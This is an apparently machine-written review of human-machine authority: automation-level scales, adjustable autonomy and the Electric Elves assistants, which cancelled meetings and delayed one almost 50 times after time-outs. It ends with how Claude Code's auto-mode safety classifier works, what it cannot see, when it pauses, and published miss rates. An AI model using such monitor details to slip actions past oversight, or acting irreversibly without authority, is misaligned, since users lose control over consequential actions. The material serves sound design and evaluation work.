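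The claim that automation changes the remaining work is hardly in dispute, because it is also the central premise of Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model. The premise about what levels leave out is also largely correct. This shows that levels are incomplete, but it doesn't show that designers can do without them. Designers with a full list of what the employee must be able to see would still have to decide whether the agent must wait for her answer.

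### Can control and automation both be high?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, attacks a different assumption, that more automation has to mean less human control. He replaces the single line with two axes, one for each, so that a design can be high on both:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A surgical robot that makes a surgeon's cuts more precise |
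| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman thinks the top right corner, where human control and automation are both high, is for complex, poorly understood work in changing conditions. An airbag belongs elsewhere because it has to act before anyone could approve it, and so does a piano, because people want to play it themselves. He also warns against too much human control and too much automation. An ignition lock that tests a driver's breath for alcohol rightly limits human control. Too much automation contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight control system relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it.

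Whether the two axes are independent depends on what "control" covers. For one decision at one moment, the older scale is right to require a choice, because the machine either waits for approval or doesn't. The surgical robot seems to avoid this choice because the surgeon and the robot control different parts of the work. She decides where to cut, and the robot steadies and refines the movement. The four-stage model can describe this as low automation in choosing an action and high automation in carrying it out. Shneiderman knows of the four-stage model but thinks it still presents full automation as the goal.

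His model is therefore most useful for correcting designers who take away a person's controls merely because the machine is doing more. But it doesn't remove the trade-off. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people recovered poorly when the computer had been carrying out the actions, and the surgical robot also carries out some of the actions itself. A surgeon could have excellent control while the robot works and still find it hard to finish by hand if it stops.

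Shneiderman also disagrees with some of his fellow critics. Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues want machines to be better team members, whereas Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should support what people do. Under either view, designers still need to decide what the operator can see and change.

### Levels as description

Defenders of levels can answer much of this by saying that the scale was always a vocabulary for describing and comparing systems, never a specification that engineers could build from. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Even the Defense Science Board, in the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, accepted that levels had served to describe what was happening in a system. Without a way to say which of two systems was more automated, nobody could have combined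 the 18 studies, and Jamieson and Skraaning could not have tested the result on nuclear crews.

Some defenders want to keep more than that. David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in the 1999 experiment, opened a journal debate with an article critical of the levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the complaints the article acknowledged, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wanted to refine the levels, partly because they are handy and partly because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. In the same debate, Wickens argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in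 others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

The modest defence suits the 1978 scale better than the 2000 model, which came with a procedure for choosing levels by their likely effects on people. A designer who follows that procedure relies on a prediction that is much better supported for students doing simple tasks than for professionals doing complex ones. She can use a level to record that an agent may merge two records without asking. But to learn whether the employee would notice and fix a bad merge, she would do better to stage some failures and watch than to infer the answer from the level.

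## Adjustable autonomy: deciding when control changes hands

The right level of automation for a decision can change during the day. An employee may answer an agent's questions within a minute at her desk but take an hour when she is travelling, so an agent that always has to wait for her approval loses much more time when she is away. Adjustable autonomy lets the division of authority change with the circumstances. Each change is a transfer of control, which hands a decision from the machine to the person or back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes deciding whether and when to make these transfers as arguably the fundamental problem of the field.

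### Who makes the change

An operator can transfer control by taking the controls or switching a robot to another mode. A machine can also transfer control, for example by asking for help when it is stuck. Or a designer can set a rule in advance, such as letting the agent decide once a question has gone unanswered for five minutes. A machine that transfers control is also following a program, but that program may take the current situation into account, while a fixed rule responds to one trigger regardless of what else has happened.

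Researchers define "adjustable autonomy" differently. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) calls autonomy "adjustable" when the operator changes the mode and "adaptive" when the robot does. Scerri and colleagues use "adjustable" more broadly. So does *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), which also applies the term to changes that a system makes because the operator seems tired or distracted.

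In one experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 11 people each managed three simulated robots that had to tag three opponents. A game of Tetris interrupted them at random, and they could not watch or command the robots while it lasted. The experimenters measured how often at least one robot was close enough to detect an opponent. In the two best of the five arrangements they tried, a robot without a command began searching by itself. Pure remote control was worst. Goodrich and colleagues warn that a robot may change its mode when it shouldn't, which could cancel the benefit.

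The direction of a transfer also matters. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes rules under which a person may take control from a robot without its agreement, but the robot regains control only if both agree. A time-out, by contrast, gives the machine control when the person does nothing. She may have agreed to that arrangement in general, but her silence doesn't show that she agrees to this transfer, because she may not have seen the question.

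### The Electric Elves

The best-known lesson about time-outs comes from Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California began using in 2000. Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, which had only clues such as her location, but constant questions would have annoyed her, and the other people at the meeting needed an answer too.

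The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded what its user chose in various situations and whether she wanted it to make such choices itself in future, and a standard learning program turned these records into rules. When the rules left a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer, even while her colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore made Friday act alone if the user hadn't answered within five minutes.

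This worked better, but once the assistants were running around the clock, some of their mistakes were dramatic. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out. His Friday also wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples. One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the annoyance to everyone else.

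The time limit stopped Friday from waiting indefinitely but did not improve its judgement. Friday had passed the decision to the user because she was better placed to make it, and after five minutes without a reply Friday knew no more than before. The same limit also applied to postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, which is a small nuisance, and to cancelling one with the director, which may be hard to put right.

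### Planning a sequence of transfers

Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan several steps ahead. Their transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of transfers, each of which happens only if nobody has yet made the decision. They write H for giving control to the human and A for giving it to the agent, with a time limit in brackets. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself if the human hasn't. The failed version of Friday used this strategy every time it asked its user.

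A strategy can also include D, an action that gains time by changing the arrangement with other people. For example, Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes and keep waiting for its user. Everyone else must then change their plans, but this may do less harm than making a bad decision or leaving a room full of people waiting for news.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely they are. The calculation has four inputs:

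- Decision quality, Q(t), is the expected value of a decision made at time t by whoever has control. It includes the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.
- Response probability, P(t), describes how likely a decision is to arrive at each moment.
- Waiting cost, W(t), is the harm to others from having no decision until time t.
- The cost and value of delay are the price of D and the amount of time it buys.

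Without a D, the expected utility of a strategy is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to infinity.

For each moment, the formula takes the value of a decision made then, subtracts the cost of having waited for it, and weights the result by the probability that the decision comes at that moment. For a strategy with several steps, the calculation treats each step separately. If the human has control until time T and the agent then decides at once, the expected utility is

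If an agent asks a human to make a decision, and makes it itself when no reply has come by time T, the expected utility is EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to T, plus (probability of no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]. Here P(t) is the probability density of the human replying at time t, Q_H(t) is the quality of the human's decision at that time, Q_A(T) is the quality of the agent's decision at time T, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t.

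If the strategy includes a D, the penalty for using it is subtracted from the total, and the penalty for waiting then builds up as if less time had passed.

### A worked example

Suppose a decision is worth 10 if the human makes it and 6 if the agent does. The human's response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of two minutes, so after four minutes of silence she is as likely to reply in the next minute as she was at the start. Each minute of waiting reduces the decision's value by 1, and if it is still unmade at minute 5, the value falls by another 20.

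The agent alone can decide at once, for a value of 6. If the human alone decides, her decision is worth 10 and the average wait costs 2. The probability that she hasn't replied by minute 5 is e^(−2.5), or 8.2 percent, so the missed deadline costs another 1.64 on average. That leaves 6.36. (Scerri and colleagues' model stops counting waiting costs at the deadline, which would give 6.52. Here they continue until she replies.)

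Under H(5)A, she replies in time in 91.8 percent of cases, and the agent decides in the rest. Nobody waits longer than five minutes, so the average wait falls to 1.836 minutes. The result is 9.179 + 0.493 − 1.836, or about 7.84, which is better than the result of leaving the decision entirely to either of them.

The agent's decision might instead be worth −30 because an error could not be undone, for example if it deleted customer records that had no copy. The table compares both cases and adds two strategies in which the agent, if it has no reply by minute 5, moves the deadline to minute 10 at a loss of 1.

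| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 6 | Agent's decision worth −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 6.00 | −30.00 |
| Human alone | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| H(5)A: the agent decides at minute 5 | 7.84 | 4.88 |
| Buy time at minute 5; the agent decides at minute 10 | 7.90 | 7.66 |
| Buy time at minute 5; the human keeps the decision | 7.78 | 7.78 |

When an error would be irreversible, the value of H(5)A falls to 4.88, and the human alone does better. The agent would decide in only about one case in 12, but those cases lower the average value by almost 3 points. Getting more time raises the value back to 7.66, mainly because she replies within ten minutes in 99.3 percent of cases, so the agent hardly ever has to decide.

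Even at minute 10, the agent shouldn't decide. If the human keeps the decision past the deadline, the expected result from then on is 10 for her decision, minus 2 for the further wait, minus 20 for the missed deadline, or −12. That is much better than the −30 expected from the agent's decision. In this example, a time-out that hands the decision to the agent at the deadline helps only if the agent's decision is worth more than −12.

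Designers therefore have to choose what happens when a time-out expires as carefully as they choose its length. If the agent's likely errors are easy to reverse, it is often sensible to let the agent decide. If they are irreversible, the time-out should lead to a safer action, such as postponing the decision or passing it to someone else who can make it. The same applies to the fallback rules in coding agents. For the cases in the right-hand column, missing a deadline is less harmful than letting the agent make an irreversible error.

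Scerri and colleagues also suggest, as future work, that when an action is reversible, the agent could make the decision and let the user reverse it. That would reduce the harm from a mistake, but only if the user notices the mistake in time to undo it.

### When to take over and when to buy time

Scerri and colleagues also derive three lemmas. Under Lemma 1, an agent should take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of continuing to wait exceeds the benefit of getting the human's better decision. The total cost of a long wait does not by itself justify taking over. If the human is always equally likely to reply in the next minute and waiting costs don't accelerate, the comparison is the same at every moment, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

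The worked example behaves this way if the extra cost at minute 5 is removed. The human alone is then worth 8, while H(5)A is still worth 7.84, so the agent should never take over. A takeover is worthwhile only because of the deadline. With the deadline in place and an agent's decision worth 6, taking over before minute 5 would also be a mistake, because each further minute of waiting lowers the value by at most 1 and brings a 39 percent chance of a human decision worth 4 more.

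According to Lemma 2, postponing a decision is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than the postponement itself costs. In the example, if the human keeps the decision throughout, a postponement at minute 5 would be worthwhile at any cost up to about 18. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time was most valuable when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely. Extra time makes little difference when the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

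Lemma 3 states that no single number of delays is best for every situation. Any number can be best, given some combination of response times, harm from waiting and decision quality. In practice, a third postponement usually annoys people more than the first, which limits how often the agent should postpone. One Friday agent, which had no such limit, delayed a meeting almost 50 times.

No strategy is therefore best in every situation, and a complicated one may be worse than asking and waiting. Scerri and colleagues tested this on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When delay did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When the harm from delay rose quickly, it was usually best to give that party a short time to answer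 and then let the agent act.

### How Friday chose its strategy

Comparing every possible strategy would have taken too long, and the user's circumstances could change halfway through one. The new version of Friday therefore used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices whose results are uncertain. The model describes the situation as a state, which for a meeting included who had control, whether the user had replied, how soon the meeting would start and where the user was. Each meeting had about 2,800 possible states.

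In each state, Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether she would attend. The model contained probabilities for what would happen next, such as the user replying or moving from her office to the meeting room. It assigned a reward to a meeting that took place, and a larger one if the user attended. It also assigned penalties for keeping people waiting, changing the time and interrupting the user. The penalty for a fourth postponement was infinite, so Friday could never choose it.

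A standard algorithm then worked out a policy, which lists the best action for every state, taking account of what was likely to follow. Under one policy, Friday asked the user, waited when she didn't answer, and later postponed the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. If she had gone somewhere else in the meantime, Friday could have acted differently under the same policy.

Location made a large difference because users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the researchers calculated a utility of 41.9 for asking first and then letting Friday decide, 14.8 for letting Friday decide at once, and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and not asking both had a utility of 14.6.

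Friday's policy asked the user most often when rescheduling was moderately disruptive. When it was only slightly disruptive, mistakes did little harm and Friday could decide alone. When it was very disruptive, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. Higher stakes therefore don't always call for more questions, because when one option is clearly too disruptive, the agent may have little reason to ask.

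Not every decision needed such elaborate planning. Other agents in Friday's system ran auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting, and conditions hardly varied from one auction to the next. To decide when to close the bidding, the researchers wrote three lines of code that gave the human team leader a chance to decide and then let the agent do so. On records of past auctions, this code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full model had. A rule fixed in advance can therefore work well if response times and the harm caused by delay stay roughly the same. The five-minute rule failed for meetings because these varied.

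### Limits that users could set

Some users wanted guarantees as well as good average results. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions or situations. Several users forbade Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask them before acting in certain circumstances, such as when they were in the office at the time of the meeting and knew they would answer.

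Friday gave these limits priority over expected utility, so it couldn't break a prohibition however large the apparent gain. Its planning algorithm also had to avoid any step that might lead to a situation where the user's prohibitions ruled out every action. Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy that passes this check will never break a prohibition. The proof assumes that the model includes everything that could happen, which is easier to achieve for a calendar than for a company's computer systems.

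Such limits are especially useful for irreversible actions. In the worked example, the best strategy depends on knowing that the agent's decision is worth −30 rather than 6. A user who forbids the agent to delete records without asking her doesn't have to quantify the harm. She loses the benefit of letting the agent act alone when it would have been right, but that loss is probably small for a rare and serious action.

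Ten people used the assistants heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. It never repeated the four serious mistakes, and its remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging evidence from daily use, but the users were the researchers' own group and were not compared with people working without the assistants. Some users also adapted to Friday by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

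### What AI agents require

In a 2026 paper for the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community, Mirsky and colleagues recommend this older work as a basis for controlling AI agents. An agent would use it to choose between acting, asking for information, seeking authorisation and returning control. But they think the models must also account for uncertain tool outcomes, reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available.

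Tool outcomes matter because an AI agent's command can fail halfway or change something unexpected, whereas Friday's model treated a postponement as certain to work. If the agent then loses contact with the tool, it may not know whether the action took place, and retrying could repeat it. The older formula can include reversibility as part of decision quality, but only if somebody has estimated the harm. An agent working with an unfamiliar database may not know whether a deletion is worth 6 or −30.

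Permissions are harder to fit into Scerri and colleagues' model. It includes everyone who is capable of making a decision, but an agent may be capable of a decision that it has no right to make, and a time-out does not give it that right. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore treats authorisation as a requirement for acting rather than as another penalty to weigh against the benefits. Its agents can stay silent, ask, offer help that the user may reject, or act. While authorisation is unknown, they may ask for it but may not take any external action, however useful the action seems. This rule is better for shared systems than a large penalty, because a large enough expected benefit could outweigh any penalty.

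To judge whether its user was available, Friday had her calendar and often her location. An AI agent may have only an unanswered message to go on, and its user could be busy, asleep or no longer in the job. Even when the user can be reached, Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing her a decision is ineffective if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. The older model would still assign such a transfer the full value of a human decision unless the designer had lowered that value.

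They also want users to be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and range of tasks without listing every action. They recommend that the software coordinating several agents record who is responsible for each unfinished commitment. For example, if an agent postpones an invoice run to wait for an answer and a failure follows, it should tell the people affected instead of just calling the language model again. The paper does not test these proposals.

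### Learning when to ask

A designer also needs estimates of the four inputs, which few users could supply. One solution is to learn from what people do. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks on websites with an AI agent that they could pause or override at any time. People stepped in to correct errors, to express preferences they hadn't mentioned, or to get the agent past something it couldn't handle. Some gave control back quickly, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

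Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. The best one was right on 85.3 percent of steps, but so was a rule that never predicted an intervention, because interventions were rare. A fairer measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, combines the share of interventions a model caught with the share of its warnings that were correct. The trained model scored 0.302, against 0.286 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general model without this training, so the timing of interventions was still hard to predict.

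Sixteen people tried a web agent that asked for help only when the trained model predicted that they would intervene. Their ratings were 36.8 percent higher on average than earlier ratings of an agent without the prediction. Only four of them had used both versions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement. A model trained on interventions also learns when people stepped in, which can differ from when they should have. If a person misses a serious error, the model learns that no question was needed. Like Friday's first rules, the model allows only asking or continuing, so a designer still has to decide what happens if nobody answers.

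The quality of the human's decision can change too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) trained a system to decide when to pass a case to a human expert, taking into account how many cases the expert had already handled. The system did better than earlier methods that assumed the expert's performance stayed constant. In the older formula, this means letting Q fall as the person's workload rises.

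Other recent systems calculate when to ask instead of learning it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model based on the time a user needs to check an agent's work, find an error, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. The model places checks to minimize the expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, this reduced the time per task by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. But the model considers only time, and it assumes that the user can correct a mistake and repeat the work. That assumption fails for an email sent to the wrong customer, so a check before sending would need a separate rule.

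An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it loses less time waiting. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

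Withdrawal can increase the manager's work. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, it raised the probability that she had to answer from 50 to 75 percent, because the agent asked at once instead of searching first. The total cost still fell from 3.60 to 3.55 because the work finished sooner. The model assumes that the agent already has good estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the manager is available. It also assumes that the agent cannot guess, so a question remains open until the agent finds the answer or the manager gives it.

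Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask makes it more likely to guess. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Agents limited to between one and three optional questions kept 86 to 94 percent of the task score they had achieved with unlimited questions, and the burden on users fell by 36 to 73 percent. The burden measure counted questions and added a penalty for any that were hard to read or unnecessary. When each agent also checked its questions against a record of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by another 13 percent.

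Once an agent has used up its questions, the system refuses any further optional ones and the agent continues without an answer. Running out of questions therefore has much the same effect as an expired time-out. The experiment avoids the worst consequence by exempting confirmations that the customer-service rules require, so an agent with no questions left must still get them.

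## Autonomy levels and permission modes for AI agents

A designer can choose one autonomy level for the whole agent, or a product can check whether each action needs a person's confirmation as the agent works. Most recent proposals for AI agents take the first approach, while coding agents such as Claude Code take the second.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They treat this as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. They illustrate five levels of autonomy using one agent with a fixed model and set of tools, which is asked at each level to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. Each level is named after the user's role.

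| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | She plans and runs the whole job, and the agent acts only when she asks or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads reports while she analyses data | She can edit the plan and the agent's work, divide up the tasks, and take over at any time |
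| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks her for direction | She can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the data and the report's format, and asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | She can supply passwords, approve or refuse, and list in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone and works around obstacles | She can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

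An "operator" here directs all the work herself, whereas engineers use the word for anyone who supervises a machine.

A level 3 agent might ask the user, as a consultant, what the report should contain. At level 4 the user is an approver, so the agent picks a format itself and asks her to confirm it. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that a disengaged user will approve whatever appears, and they leave open how to prevent this. They expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a closed test environment where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

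### Comparison with the ten-level scale

Some of the roles correspond roughly to Sheridan and Verplank's levels. An operator's agent works between levels 2 and 5, since it offers options and acts on approval. An approver's agent works at level 5 for consequential actions and at level 7 or 8 for everything else. An observer's agent works at level 7 or 8 for all actions.

Approval is halfway up the older scale but second from the top in Feng and colleagues' list, because their list describes a whole job rather than a single decision. On their list, an employee who approves only three of an agent's 900 merges still counts as an approver.

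None of the five roles matches the veto window that defines level 6. If an agent announces a merge and waits ten minutes for an objection, its user is less involved than an approver but more involved than an observer. The collaborator role is just as hard to place on the older scale, because the user and the agent work on separate tasks at the same time and can swap them.

The five roles cover override in more detail than the ten levels, which don't include stopping the agent. Feng and colleagues specify which users can take over, which can only pause the agent, and which have only an off-switch.

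They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so the approver can be software, whereas level 5 of the older scale requires a person to approve. An agent that "needs its user's approval" may therefore act without any human seeing the request.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

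A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. A developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool for changing a database, or after moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. This rule is sensible for shared systems, because the same agent can do much more harm once other people depend on what it changes.

The proposed test starts by giving the agent tasks with no help. If it reaches a set pass rate, the testers class it as level 5. Otherwise they repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it passes. But an agent can fail the first round either because it can't do the work or because it is designed to wait for an answer, and testers could tell which only from the record of what the user did, not from the pass rate. This part of the test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues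 wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

Certifying an agent's autonomy level is also harder when users can change it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code anywhere from L1 to L4, depending on its settings. A certificate for the highest available level would describe the loosest setting, which may not be the one in use. Claude Code's permission rules also change with frequent updates, and a certifier would have to decide which updates count as minor.

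### Permission, capability and reversibility

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. It gives every agent two ratings, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). Bradshaw and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction for robots. Zheng and colleagues add a procedure for setting the permission rating.

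Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the most autonomy it may have. They then consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they lower the allowed level until it is acceptable. At A1, the agent performs one limited task when a person calls it. At A2, it only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other protection. At A4, people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps, and at A5, the organisation delegates the authority to decide. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application.

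One of the two deployed examples finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out the whole job, so it is rated C4, but the company limits it to A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise, because a sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

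The ceiling on autonomy is questionable. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capability can safely work alone on a simple, well-defined task, as a thermostat does. Zheng and colleagues accept this in principle, but their table limits a C1 system to A1. They also call the drilling system's repairs reversible, despite warning that a repair could corrupt data elsewhere. An engineer might undo the repair and still have to find every report that had used the bad data.

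Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, deal with reversibility more directly. They keep Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, though their observer may intervene, and add five levels of agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect:

1. It works only with the text it receives.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
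4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

On this view, reversibility is a property of the action, whoever approves it. If the employee approves a bad merge, it is just as hard to undo as if the agent had made it without asking. Requiring approval reduces the agent's autonomy and may prevent the mistake, but it doesn't change its agency.

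Feng and colleagues describe autonomy and agency as separately adjustable. Safin and Balta reply that each constrains the other, because an agent that works alone has fewer people to catch its errors and so needs tighter limits on what it can affect. One such limit is write staging, in which the agent writes to a draft and a separate step makes the change official. The database agent could prepare all 900 merges this way without touching the records that sales and billing use.

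An example from Safin and Balta shows how hard it can be to classify an action as reversible or irreversible. A system for a public body sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible office. Safin and Balta count sending an email as reversible because the recipient can correct a mistake. That is reasonable for a misdirected receipt, but if the document contained private information, the wrong office would already have read it.

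An action can also become harder to reverse over time, as merging the father's and son's records did once a colleague had edited the merged record. A designer therefore needs to estimate both whether an action is reversible at first and how long it will stay that way.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code sets authority for each action separately. It asks for approval, blocks the action or lets it run, depending on the user's rules and the permission mode. Anthropic's documentation describes six modes:

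| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading, and commands that change nothing | The user approves or refuses |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the project folder | The user approves or refuses |
| Plan | Research for a plan | Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most file edits in the project folder | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks most of them |
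| Don't ask | What manual mode permits, plus actions the user has allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few especially dangerous actions still get a check |

Manual mode is level 5, management by consent, and bypass mode is close to level 7. "Don't ask" mode does not fit any of the ten levels, because the machine neither acts nor consults anyone.

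Users can add rules that always allow an action, always deny it or always require the user's approval. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass. An allow rule can be narrow, such as letting the agent run a project's tests, or broad, such as letting it run any Python program. The broad rule is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

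Many users grant agents broad permissions. According to Anthropic's August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for languages such as Python that permit nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

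A product can therefore move from level 5 towards level 7 without its maker changing anything. Users approved 97 percent of the permission requests they saw but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic gave these habits as a reason for making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, unless an organisation or user has set a different mode.

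### How auto mode decides

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it applies the user's rules first, so a rule to deny an action or ask the user takes effect before the classifier is involved. When it enters auto mode, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. After applying the user's rules, it permits reading and most edits in the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

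Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and can allow the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But without this context, if the agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

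The classifier must also work out what the user has authorised. A request to "clean up" old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server. If the classifier blocks an action, the user can clear most blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. Her approval normally covers only that one action. She can also forbid something in conversation, such as publishing changes yet, but the history of a long session is sometimes shortened, which may remove the message containing the prohibition. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

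Several default rules are meant to protect other people's work. The classifier is supposed to block changes to shared infrastructure, deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name, and commands on a shared computing cluster that would also affect other users' jobs. These rules depend partly on who owns a resource, a factor that none of the autonomy scales include.

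When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user must approve actions manually. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. Users can't change either limit. In a run with no user present, the blocked action does not go ahead and the agent continues with other work.

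This is a transfer of control with a fixed trigger, like the time limit that Friday used for meetings. It catches an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier recognises as dangerous, but not a single irreversible action that the classifier allows, because allowed actions don't count towards the limit.

Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. These prohibitions are a weaker guarantee than Friday's users had, because they work only if the classifier recognises what a command would do.

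### What the classifier misses

A classifier can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. The published miss rates differ enormously:

| Test | Actions that should have been blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |
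| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% |

In all four rows, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 10,000 harmless actions, and it blocked 0.4 percent of them. The first figure in the table is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

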